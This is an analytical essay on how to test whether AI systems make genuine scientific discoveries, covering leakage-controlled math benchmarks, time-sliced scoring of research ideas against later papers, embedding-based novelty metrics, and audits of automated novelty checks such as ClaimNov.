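In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson formed a hypothesis by connecting two groups of medical papers. One group linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much, to unusually viscous blood. The other reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with the syndrome. King notes that no publication had directly connected the two.

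The method, called literature-based discovery, is easy to automate. If some papers connect A with B, others connect B with C, and none connects A with C, a program proposes a link between A and C. Almost everything in medicine is connected to some broad term like "inflammation", so there are many proposals, and most of the work is in ranking them.

Developers have evaluated such programs in two main ways. One is to replicate Swanson's finds by giving the program only papers from before 1986 and checking how highly it ranks fish oil among possible treatments for Raynaud's syndrome. This is a reasonable check that the program works at all, but it has the same weakness as BACON's test on Kepler's law. There are only a few such finds, every developer knows them, and anyone can adjust the ranking until fish oil comes out near the top. The test also ignores the rest of the list, so a program that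 ranks fish oil third can do well even if its top two suggestions are absurd.

The other method, time-slicing, gives the program only papers from before a cutoff date and compares all its proposals with papers published afterwards. Two numbers summarize the result.

precision = proposals that later appear ÷ all proposals

recall = proposals that later appear ÷ all new links that later appear

Suppose a program reads papers up to 2010 and proposes 200 links. Papers from the next five years contain 600 new links, including 30 that the program proposed. Its precision is 30/200, or 15%, and its recall is 30/600, or 5%.

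Some of the other 170 proposals may be wrong, but others may be correct ideas that nobody has tested or even thought of. If a fifth of these 170 would hold up and the 30 matches are good too, then 64 of the 200 proposals, or 32%, are good. If a program had proposed Swanson's hypothesis from papers up to 1980, an evaluator who compared its output with papers from 1981 to 1985 would have counted it as a miss.

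A match can be misleading too. If the evaluator counts any paper that mentions both A and C, a paper reporting that a treatment failed will count as a success. High precision is good evidence that a program can anticipate what researchers will study next, but low precision could mean either that its ideas are bad or that they are far ahead of the field.

### OpenFrontiers

Time-slicing works for a program that uses only the papers it is given. A language model may have been trained on the later papers, so withholding them from the prompt doesn't hide them. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this with mathematical problems whose solutions are very recent.

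Their benchmark contains 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, along with 90 that remain open. Each has a formal statement in Lean. For 85 of the 110, the team checked a complete Lean proof or an exact certificate, such as a counterexample. Four of the 110 have claimed solutions that have not yet been verified.

A recent date isn't enough to keep a solution hidden from a model, because the published solutions to 55 of the 110 problems credit an AI system with the key mathematics. Of these, 46 at least partly credit OpenAI models. If an OpenAI model solved a problem in July, a later OpenAI model may have absorbed that work even if its ordinary training text ends in June. Yao and colleagues therefore report a second, "clean" score for each model, which excludes problems solved by models from its developer and problems whose solutions appeared by its cutoff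 date.

They tested seven models on 50 of the 200 problems, 40 solved and 10 open. Each attempt lasted up to three hours in an isolated environment, and two independent programs had to accept the proof. There were three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model could not search at all. In the second, it could search only material that was public before January 6, 2026. In the third, it could use the live web. These are the results on the 40 solved problems when the software kept restarting agents that stopped early:

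| Model | Closed-book | Old material only | Live web | Closed-book, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

The live-web scores mostly measure the ability to find a published proof and adapt it. Across all runs, models solved problems 181 times with the live web, and in 167 of those cases they had fetched a known solution. For example, no model solved Erdős problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 live-web attempts succeeded, each after the model opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof.

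The closed-book successes are also less varied than they appear in the table. In the two conditions without the live web, three problems account for 44 of the 53 successes. People had solved all three with short constructions, and the team rated them the least important of the 40. GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of the 15 problems that remained after the exclusions, but only 3 of the 25 excluded ones. If earlier OpenAI solutions had helped it much, it should have done better on the excluded ones. The exclusions probably removed many hard problems and left the easy ones.

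The failures are weak evidence about AI in general, because AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 27 of these 40 problems. Each test attempt had five processor cores and up to three hours, and effort strongly affected the scores. When the software did not restart them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two OpenAI models ended most attempts within minutes and scored 0, 2 and 0 closed-book, compared with 4, 7 and 2 when it did.

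A short calculation shows why a pass and a failure carry such different weight. Suppose a system that can make discoveries of this kind solves a given problem unaided with probability *c*, and a system that can't make them never does. Suppose also that the answer leaks to either system with probability ℓ, and that a leaked answer always produces a pass. Then a pass multiplies the odds that the system can make such discoveries by

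[*c* + (1 − *c*)ℓ] / ℓ

and a failure multiplies them by 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.4, a pass multiplies the odds by about 41 if ℓ is 1%, but only by 1.4 if ℓ is 50%. A failure multiplies them by 0.6 in both cases. So preventing leaks makes a pass far more informative, but doesn't make a failure any more so. To learn more from failures, the examiner has to raise *c*, for example by allowing more time or more attempts.

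### First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős

An examiner can lower the risk of a leak by using problems whose solutions nobody has published, as First Proof does. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that the contributors had already found short proofs for their problems but never posted them online. These proofs guarantee that each problem is solvable and give some idea of its difficulty.

In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions on correctness, novelty and citations without knowing who had written them. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. This is good evidence that current systems can prove new statements, since the exact proofs were not available to copy.

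It is weaker evidence that they can find new methods, because some of the solutions were the line-by-line translations that Porto reported. Co-Scientist's bacterial hypothesis had a similar weakness, since the question included part of the answer. Choosing problems with short proofs may also favor problems close to existing work. Once the organizers release the proofs, later models may be trained on them, so each set of problems is fully secret only for the first round of testing.

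FrontierMath Erdős tests models on 68 conjectures that had no known proof or disproof in August 2026, so a model whose training ended before then had no complete solution to memorize. The examiners don't need a solution to grade answers, because Lean checks the proofs.

In the main experiment, each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other four models settled none. The total of five settled conjectures mentioned earlier includes results from additional attempts, some with larger budgets.

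Fixing the list in advance also makes the failures visible. Terence Tao has complained that companies announce AI successes in mathematics but not failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. On this list, one model solved 2 of 68 conjectures, or about 3%, for roughly $10,000 per solution. It never settled 63 of them, including 56 that it attempted between two and five times each.

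The benchmark loses its protection against contamination as people and AI systems solve its problems. They had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, which leaves at most 51 for testing a model with training data from after that date. The benchmark's creators recommend removing solved conjectures and comparing all models on the rest.

A success on this test shows that a machine can produce a proof that is new, as far as anyone knows, though its ideas may be old. A failure may mean that the model lacked the right idea, or that it had one but could not rebuild the necessary background theory in Lean within the budget. Neither outcome shows whether a machine can pose a good conjecture, because Erdős and the mathematicians around him had already posed the conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges this limit and quotes the mathematician Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement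 of a crucial lemma than to prove it.

### Scoring ideas against later papers

Two studies from 2026 apply time-slicing to research ideas, where the machine has to choose the question itself. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) set the cutoff at June 2023 and compared two methods of generating ideas about AI, both using Llama 3.3. One method started from a particular paper and searched for related papers published before the cutoff, while the other received only a topic name. Each method produced 100 ideas, which Jiang compared with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

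A program converted each idea and paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted them as a match if their similarity was at least 0.96. Each matching paper then received a score:

paper score = 0.6 × (citations, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a top conference

Each idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had no match. Of the ideas based on earlier papers, 81% had a match, compared with 42% of those based on topic names. The two groups' average scores were 0.297 and 0.119, respectively. A model judge rated the two groups almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

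The main problem with this test is that the answers were not hidden from the model. Its training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may have included papers from the first six months of the answer period. One of the study's main examples of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that its developers published in August 2023, within that gap. Jiang describes the gap as a safety margin against leaks, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before the cutoff.

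The matching is also loose. Similarity scores for AI texts almost all fall between 0.91 and 0.98, so the threshold of 0.96 separates texts that are all rated very similar. At a threshold of 0.93, nearly every idea had a match and the first group's advantage nearly disappeared. Ideas that start from a specific paper also use more specific terms, which could bring them closer to later papers on the same subject even if they don't anticipate what those papers found.

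The median score in the first group was 0.403. The simplest way to get that number is to match a top-conference paper with hardly any citations, which would score just over 0.4. A typical idea's score therefore probably reflects where the matching paper appeared more than how influential it was.

Among the ideas based on earlier papers, the ones that the model judge rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but a truly unusual idea would also be less likely to match what hundreds of other researchers did in the next 30 months. Jiang acknowledges that the score favors conformity. This bias makes the correlation hard to interpret.

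The other study is by a different Tao, the AI researcher Jinkai Tao. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads papers on a topic in two-month batches, updates its notes after each batch, and proposes about three hypotheses at a time. They ran it on 50 machine learning topics and counted a hypothesis as a hit if a model judge rated its agreement with a later paper at least 6 out of 10.

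They compared the basic system with one that received all the papers in a single prompt, and with a fuller version that also labeled each change in the literature, for example as a contradiction or a gap.

| System | Hypotheses per topic | Hit rate | Topics with a hit | Originality | Falsifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.3 | 5.8% | 36 of 50 | 4.20 | 7.86 |
| Single prompt | 13.7 | 3.0% | 15 of 50 | 4.77 | 7.71 |
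| Full | 17.8 | 1.4% | 11 of 50 | 5.64 | 7.84 |

The basic system had a hit on 72% of topics, the figure the study emphasizes, largely because it made many guesses per topic. If each of 17.3 guesses has a 5.8% chance of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.942^17.3, or about 64%. The 5.8% hit rate per guess is more useful, and it means that about 16 out of 17 hypotheses had no match.

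The last two columns come from a model judge that saw only the hypotheses. The version with the highest originality rating had by far the fewest hits, as in HindSight. All three systems scored high on falsifiability, which the study's appendix attributes to the prompt template. The template required every hypothesis to name a baseline, an expected observation and an evaluation plan, so any text that filled it in looked testable. The falsifiability scores therefore don't show which system has better ideas.

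The hits tended to combine recent work. For one hit, the system read four papers on making a common method of training language models more stable and proposed combining their techniques. A matching paper appeared 15 months later. In the full version, hypotheses that followed from several papers reaching similar conclusions had a hit rate of 3.8%, compared with 0.8% for those that followed from contradictions. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such a system could encourage researchers to crowd into popular subjects.

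The study reports that hypotheses preceded the matching papers by 404 days on average. This overstates the lead, because the study dates each hypothesis by the batch of papers in the prompt, not by the model that generated it. A hypothesis "generated" in March 2024 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025. The prompt contained nothing published after March 2024, but the model's training data did. One sentence in the study gives two cutoffs for that data, 2024 or earlier and before the second quarter of 2025. Three of the study's four printed examples match papers from January or February 2025, which could conceivably have been in the training data. The fourth matches a paper from February 2026, which could not have been.

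If the answer period is properly hidden, a high hit rate would show that a system can predict where a field is going. That is useful, but it is a different skill from finding something nobody else would have found. A low hit rate is as ambiguous as low precision is for Swanson's method. To help interpret both results, evaluators could mix in proposals copied from the "future work" sections of earlier papers as a control, and measure how often those score as hits.

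### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to hide a discovery from a language model is to train it only on text from before the discovery. A model whose training text ends in 1914, for example, could not have read Einstein's 1915 papers on general relativity. If it derived the theory's equations from a neutral question, memory would be a poor explanation. Such a derivation would be stronger evidence that a machine can make a major discovery than any result from BACON or HindSight.

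Keeping out later knowledge would take a lot of care. A scan of a book from 1900 may include a preface from 1950, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. Developers also usually train a model to answer questions using sample conversations, which can introduce modern ideas if people or current models write them. Asking the model about later events, such as how the First World War ended, is a partial check.

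The question can give away part of the answer, as the choice of variables did for BACON. Astronomers in 1914 knew that Mercury's orbit was rotating about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicted, but this was one of many unexplained observations. An examiner who singles it out and suggests that the explanation may involve the geometry of space has already supplied much of Einstein's insight. A fairer test would give the model a long list of the period's open problems and let it choose.

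If a model trained only on text from before 1915 failed to discover general relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret. Far less such text survives than developers use to train a current model, so the model would probably be worse at reasoning in general. Examiners could measure this by giving it exercises from physics textbooks of the time. If it couldn't do those, its failure to discover general relativity would show nothing about whether a stronger model could.

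### Models made to forget

Unlearning avoids this weakness by starting with a current model. Developers adjust the model until it no longer produces a chosen result, then test whether it can work the result out again from what remains.

Choosing what to remove is difficult. Quadratic reciprocity, the theorem about pairs of primes mentioned earlier, has more than 200 published proofs. More general theorems imply it, and a standard method for calculating with remainders depends on it. If any of this material remains, the model may be able to reconstruct the theorem easily. But removing all of it may also remove the number theory that a person would need to discover the theorem.

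It is also hard to confirm that the knowledge is gone. Unlearning can suppress an answer without erasing the information behind it, so a model that seems to rediscover the theorem may only have recovered it. One way to check is to train the model briefly on unrelated mathematics. If the theorem comes back, unlearning had only suppressed it.

Success on an unlearning test would therefore be convincing only if attempts to recover the theorem directly had failed. A failure would need a different control. The developers could test the altered model on neighboring theorems of similar difficulty that they had not tried to remove. If it can no longer prove those either, the procedure has damaged its general ability, and the failure is not evidence that the model is unable to make discoveries.

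## Can an automatic literature search decide novelty?

The tests in the previous section rely on an examiner who knows the answer or can at least check it. A newly generated idea has no answer key, so developers compare it with prior art instead. A novelty check automates this comparison and passes or rejects each idea. Current checks are fairly good at recognizing an old idea once the right paper is found. Finding that paper is harder, and some checks also reject most new ideas.

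### Four steps and two kinds of error

A typical check works like this:

1. A language model extracts the claims that the idea makes.
2. A search retrieves earlier papers that resemble the idea.
3. A model or a formula compares the idea with each paper.
4. A rule or a model judge decides whether the idea passes.

The idea generator built by Chenglei Si and colleagues skips the first step and compares whole proposals. As Gupta and Pruthi (2025) explain in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, a language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, until it has collected 100 papers or finished ten rounds. The model then picks the ten most relevant papers and compares the proposal with each. If any is substantially similar, the system discards the proposal.

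This filter removed only about 1% of the generated proposals, which could mean that nearly all of them were new or that the filter missed nearly all the old ones. To tell which, one needs to know how many old ideas the filter catches and how often it wrongly rejects a new one.

### Unusual pairs of journals

Researchers were measuring novelty long before language models could compare texts, mostly in order to study science itself. One well-known method uses only a paper's reference list. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi (2013) and three coauthors examined 17.9 million papers and counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same list. They then shuffled the citations at random, while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, and counted again. Each pair of journals gets the score

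*z* = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If two journals appear together 60 times in a year, and the shuffled counts average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, then *z* is −4 and the pairing is unusual. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a *z* of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper's median *z* measures how conventional its references are overall, and its 10th-percentile *z* indicates whether they include some unusual pairings. Among papers with a highly conventional median and some unusual pairings, 9.1% reached the top 5% by citations. The rate was 5.8% for conventional papers without unusual pairings, 5.3% for less conventional papers with them, and 2.1% for papers with neither feature.

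These findings are about which papers become popular, and they don't establish that *z* measures novelty. The score measures how unusual a paper's reference list is, even when the idea is not new. A study that applies a textbook statistical method to medieval shipping records might cite an odd mixture of journals, while a proof of a famous conjecture that cited only number theory journals would look conventional. A machine-written hypothesis may have no reference list, and a generator rewarded for low *z* scores could simply add strange citations.

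### Distance and density

Embedding measures compare what papers say, using the kind of number lists (embeddings) that HindSight used to match ideas with later papers. The distance between two texts is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Let *r*(*P*) be the average distance from paper *P* to its *k* nearest papers in a pool of earlier work. Three common scores are:

- **Minimum distance:** the distance from *P* to the single nearest paper.
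- **Relative density:** the percentage of *P*'s neighbors *Q* for which *r*(*Q*) is smaller than *r*(*P*).
- **Local outlier factor:** roughly, the average of *r*(*P*)/*r*(*Q*) over those neighbors.

The outlier factor and the relative density score adjust for how crowded a field is. If *r*(*P*) is 0.12 and each neighbor's own average is 0.05, the outlier factor is 2.4 and the relative density score is 100, so *P* looks new. If each neighbor's average is 0.30 instead, the scores for the same paper fall to 0.4 and 0.

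Unfamiliar wording or an odd subject raises the minimum distance, and isolation raises the other two scores, even when the idea is not new. A paragraph of nonsense about sheep and superconductors would score high on all three. But a small, decisive change, such as adding the one missing condition that makes a false theorem true, would barely change the text.

### Testing the measures without human ratings

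Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found a problem with testing novelty scores against the most direct human ratings available. These ratings come from the machine learning conference ICLR, which asked reviewers to rate technical novelty in 2022 and 2023. Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed. The conference had accepted 88 of the first group and rejected 99 of the second, so a score that only detected good papers would also match the novelty ratings.

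One system, RAG-Novelty, appeared to judge novelty from a literature search. It has a language model rate a paper using information about similar earlier papers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings, while no other system exceeded 0.18. But when Liu and Zhai replaced that information with information retrieved for a different paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone.

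Their benchmark therefore uses no ratings. It keeps a paper *P* fixed, changes the pool *C*, and tests whether the novelty score *s*(*P*, *C*) moves in the right direction. There are three axioms:

- **Redundancy:** the score must fall as the pool covers more of *P*. For example, *s*(*P*, *C* plus a copy of *P*) < *s*(*P*, *C*).
- **Relevance:** the score must rise as the pool becomes less relevant, for example when papers from a distant field replace *C*.
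- **Time:** the score must fall as the pool moves later. *P* should look less new against papers published just after it than against those published just before.

Liu and Zhai sampled 100 papers in each of ten areas of AI research, from pools of one to two thousand papers per area. The table shows how often each score changed in the right direction. The last three columns cover systems built for automated research. The AI Scientist has a language model search the literature and give a verdict, while AutoResearchClaw compares keywords. Liu and Zhai ran the AI Scientist's check in only three areas because of the cost.

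| Change | Minimum distance | Relative density | Outlier factor | AI Scientist | RAG-Novelty | AutoResearchClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 99% | 52% | 70% | 28% | 100% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 97% | 50% | 73% | 26% | 60% |
| Plant a quarter of the claims, each in a different paper | 66% | 53% | – | 50% | 24% | 2% |
| Use a distant field | 100% | 99% | 65% | 89% | 29% | 3% |
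| Remove the papers that *P* cites | 59% | 79% | 45% | 64% | 23% | 3% |
| Use papers from just after *P* instead of just before | 42% | 36% | 50% | 40% | 17% | 2% |

Minimum distance and relative density detect copies and paraphrases almost perfectly. They do much worse when several papers each contain a piece of the idea, because no single paper closely resembles it. A version of the outlier factor that uses only titles does little better than chance, even on exact copies.

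Real disputes over novelty are even harder. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper as a reason to doubt a submission's novelty. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the minimum-distance score in only 25% of cases and left it unchanged in the rest. This score depends only on the nearest paper, and the named paper was typically the eighth-nearest. A score based on about 20 neighbors could have changed in more than half of the cases.

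No system reliably passed the test with later papers. Papers were slightly farther from the literature that came after them (an average minimum distance of 0.259) than from the literature just before them (0.252). The weakness was general, appearing even for papers whose later pool included work that cited them. The scores probably respond to changes in vocabulary over the years.

The redundancy axiom is hard to dispute, since a copy of a paper is prior art that contains all of it. The time axiom is weaker, because later researchers may ignore a paper instead of absorbing it. The benchmark also penalizes checks that output only yes or no, because it counts ties as failures. A perfect yes-or-no check would label a new paper as new against both its own field and a distant one, and this tie would fail the relevance test. AutoResearchClaw's failures were mostly ties, so its 3% is weaker evidence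 against it than it looks.

### An audit of deployed checks

A research system needs a verdict on each idea, so a score that moves in the right direction is not enough. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited the verdicts of seven existing checks. They also tested a baseline modeled on a system called OpenNovelty and their own new check, ClaimNov.

For old ideas, the researchers started with 95 machine learning papers that appeared after March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each one as a proposal in four ways. The lightest disguise only changed "we did" to "we propose", while the heaviest began from a different problem, renamed everything and left out the numbers. Each of the 380 disguised proposals came with a pool of up to 20 papers, including the original. A good check should reject the proposal when the original is in the pool and pass it once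 the researchers take the original out.

The new ideas came from Sonnet, which generated 100 ideas from each of 30 highly cited NeurIPS 2025 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then listed each idea's contributions and looked for them in related papers from before and after the March cutoff. An idea counted as new if Opus found none of its contributions in the earlier papers and at least one in the later papers. The audit used 400 such ideas, with a median of 174 earlier papers per idea.

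Every check used Sonnet 4.6 as its judge except AutoResearchClaw, which doesn't use a model. Sonnet's training data ended in January 2026, so it did not include the later papers.

| Check | Disguises caught (of 380) | Still rejected without the original (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
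| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| OpenNovelty-style baseline | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter by Si and colleagues flagged every disguised proposal, but it also rejected 359 of the same proposals after the original was removed, along with 96% of the new ideas. Its perfect catch rate therefore means very little. Nearly the same filter removed 1% of proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's account, where it used an older Claude model and live keyword searches. The audit used a newer judge and a pool of closely related papers chosen in advance. The ideas were also different, but a jump from 1% to 96% suggests that the judge and the pool matter a great deal.

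ScholarEval rejected nothing. It produces a score without a cutoff, so the auditors had to choose one. The cutoff that worked best on this data would have caught 359 disguises but also rejected 29.5% of the new ideas. AutoResearchClaw caught most of the lightest disguises and none of the others, as expected from a keyword comparison.

Of the existing and new checks, only CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well on both counts. Many test ideas came from the same few papers, and after accounting for this, the difference between the two checks is not statistically clear.

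The table's "new" labels are uncertain. People compared 45 of the ideas labeled "new" with the 20 closest earlier papers and confirmed only 28 as new, so some of the rejections counted as false alarms were probably correct. But the strictest checks also rejected most of the 28 confirmed ideas. The filter by Si and colleagues rejected 24, and ResearchAgent rejected 27.

### How ClaimNov scores an idea

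Most good papers combine new contributions with old ones, so ClaimNov compares individual claims. A model extracts one to four claims from a proposal and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. For each claim, an embedding search retrieves the nearest earlier claims with the same label, usually 10 to 40. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete coverage), and the system converts a rating ℓ to *e* = (ℓ − 1)/4.

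With the highest ratings first, the coverage of a claim *c* is

*a*(*c*) = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

and the novelty of the proposal is

*N* = 1 − [sum of *w*(*c*)·*a*(*c*)] / [sum of *w*(*c*)]

The weight *w* is 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource.

In this example, a proposal has two claims, each with only three retrieved matches to keep the arithmetic short. The method claim's matches have ratings of 5, 3 and 1, so its coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/1.75, or 0.71. The problem claim's matches have ratings of 2, 2 and 1, so its coverage is (0.25 + 0.125 + 0)/1.75, or 0.21. The proposal's novelty is 1 − (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.21)/0.6, or about 0.62.

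Under the formula, if one earlier paper covers a claim completely and the other nine retrieved papers are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.5. An exact copy of an isolated paper would therefore score about the same as a proposal half covered by each of its ten retrieved papers.

ClaimNov uses Sonnet 4.6, rather than this number, to make the decision. The model reads the claims, their matches and the ratings, then judges whether any single earlier paper addresses the same problem with the same approach. The claim-by-claim evidence evidently helps, since the same judge rejected 11.8% of the new ideas when it read the eight nearest abstracts instead. Under a stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if an earlier paper covered any central claim, the figure was 56.8%.

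The team also inserted one contribution from an earlier paper into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov passed 91 of the altered ideas and CoI-Agent passed 76. But ClaimNov ranked the source paper first for only 25, while an ordinary keyword ranking did so for 74.

ClaimNov's low false-alarm rate may come partly from leniency. Opus had matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to earlier papers that it judged to do the same thing. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of the 407 it was tested on. Opus's labels are noisy, since people who read 15 such ideas agreed with it on nine. But a version of ClaimNov rejected only one of those nine, while the judge that read plain abstracts rejected seven. Ideas like these are closer than disguised papers to what a generator naturally produces, so the 18% deserves at least as much attention as the 97% in the main result.

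Sonnet also wrote the disguises and the new ideas, then served as the judge. All the material came from AI research, and the weights reflect the team's view of what matters in that field. In mathematics, for instance, a new method often deserves a weight above 0.2.

The most serious limit is that the audit did not test a search of the whole literature. Every disguised proposal came with a small pool of papers that included the original. When the researchers enlarged some pools from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 heavily disguised proposals instead of 35. The real literature contains many millions of papers, some of them behind paywalls or in other languages.

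### Finding the original

Gupta and Pruthi measured how well a program can find the original of a plagiarized research document by itself. They first established that some machine-written documents had unacknowledged sources. They had thirteen experts examine 50 such documents, with instructions to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Of these, 36 were new proposals from the generator by Si and colleagues, and 14 were examples that the developers of two systems had published to showcase their work.

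The experts gave 18 documents one of the two highest similarity scores. The top score meant that every part of the method matched one or two earlier papers, and the next meant that much of the method combined two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Some authors could not be reached, so the total could be as high as 36%, which is the share if one accepts the experts' remaining judgments.

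Five of the 14 showcase documents were among the confirmed cases. One proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating a language model's uncertainty. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper step by step, but the paper called the same object a weighted adjacency matrix, so a keyword search for "resonance graph" would not have found the paper.

Telling experts to assume plagiarism probably made them more suspicious. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points, and the confirmed figures account for these changes. The study also didn't have experts read human-written proposals with the same suspicion, so it doesn't show that machines borrow more than people do.

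To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Two models then tried to detect the copying:

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o's advantage in the last row may come from having written the disguises. The commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none in a sample of 36. In the cases that experts had found and authors had confirmed, OpenScholar listed the source once and Turnitin never did.

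The gap between the first two rows shows that the search was the main obstacle. If a model recognizes a source equally well no matter how it gets it, Claude's searches found the source about 58% of the time (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o's about 77%. Newer models probably search better. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so these figures measure only how often copies were caught, and a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

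### Why a good check can pass mostly old ideas

The value of a check also depends on what share of the ideas is new. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 ideas and 50 of them are new. A check that performs as ClaimNov did on the audit would catch 96.6% of the 950 old ideas and wrongly reject 1.5% of the new ones. It would pass about 49 new ideas and 32 old ones, so 60% of the ideas that pass would be new.

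In general, if a share π of all ideas is new, the check catches a share *d* of the old ones, and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then the share of passed ideas that are new is

π(1 − *f*) / [π(1 − *f*) + (1 − π)(1 − *d*)]

Other checks, or less favorable assumptions about the same check, give quite different results:

| Check | New ideas passed | Old ideas passed | Share of passed ideas that are new |
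|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov's rates on disguised papers | 49 | 32 | 60% |
| Catches every old idea, rejects half the new ones | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| ClaimNov, if the search finds the source 58% of the time | 49 | 420 | 10% |
| ClaimNov's 18% catch rate on generated ideas | 49 | 782 | 6% |

The second check is close to version 1 of the AI Scientist in the audit. Everything it passes is new, but it rejects half of the new ideas. The first check passes 56 more ideas to follow up, 24 of them new. It is the better choice if a new idea is worth more than about 2.3 times the cost of following one up. That is easily true for a quick computer experiment but may not be for a clinical trial.

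The result in the last row is hardly better than having no check, since 5% of the ideas were new at the start. The row probably overstates the problem, because the 18% is based on 407 ideas, some of which were not really old. But a developer who knows only the results on disguised papers could expect 60% and get something much closer to 10%.

### When the generator has the earlier paper

Some systems, including CoI-Agent, return a matching paper to the generator and ask for another idea. This helps only if the generator uses the paper properly. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models a paper that already contained the central contribution of the proposal they were about to write.

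Human readers could interpret 175 of the resulting proposals. Of these, 137 acknowledged that the paper was relevant, but only 61 credited it with the contribution. In 71 proposals, the model offered some other feature as its new contribution, and the same paper already covered that feature in 37 of them.

For example, a proposal might cite an earlier paper for a system that searches for information only when its confidence is low. The proposal might then present the system's controller as new, even though the same paper describes that controller. A check that only looked for a citation would pass this proposal.

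Du and colleagues got better results by separating the comparison from the rewriting. Their method first links each claim to a passage in the earlier paper, then checks whatever the proposal still presents as new, and then edits the text. It corrected 72% of 240 faulty proposals, compared with 39% for a model that had the same paper but revised the text directly. The edits make a proposal's claims about its novelty more accurate, but they don't make the underlying idea any newer.

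### Qualified novelty

Theorizer, a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, reads up to 100 papers on a question and proposes theories, most of which consist of one or two laws. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) used it to produce 2,856 theories about AI and language processing. They could not feasibly compare each law with the whole literature, so they measured "qualified novelty", which is whether a law is new relative to the papers that the search retrieved for its question, about 70 on average.

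One model compared a law with each of these papers. Another combined the results into verdicts on seven kinds of novelty, such as a new effect, a new explanation or a wider scope. This cost about $3 per law, so the team evaluated only 100 laws from each of four versions of the system. Two versions were set up to favor accuracy and two to favor novelty. In each pair, one version used the retrieved papers and the other relied only on the model's training.

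The team also tested predictions from a larger set of laws against papers published in the following six months:

| Version | Laws that claim a new effect | Laws that a later paper tested | Tested predictions that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with papers | 36% | 51% | 90% |
| Accuracy, from memory | 69% | 45% | 88% |
| Novelty, with papers | 90% | 16% | 61% |
| Novelty, from memory | 99% | 4% | 34% |

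The laws written from memory look more novel, but this may be an artifact. The model was trained on far more than 70 papers, so it could repeat a well-known result from some other paper and still be scored as novel. "Qualified" is therefore an accurate label, and it is most useful when the developers also publish the list of papers, so that a specialist can see which ones are missing.

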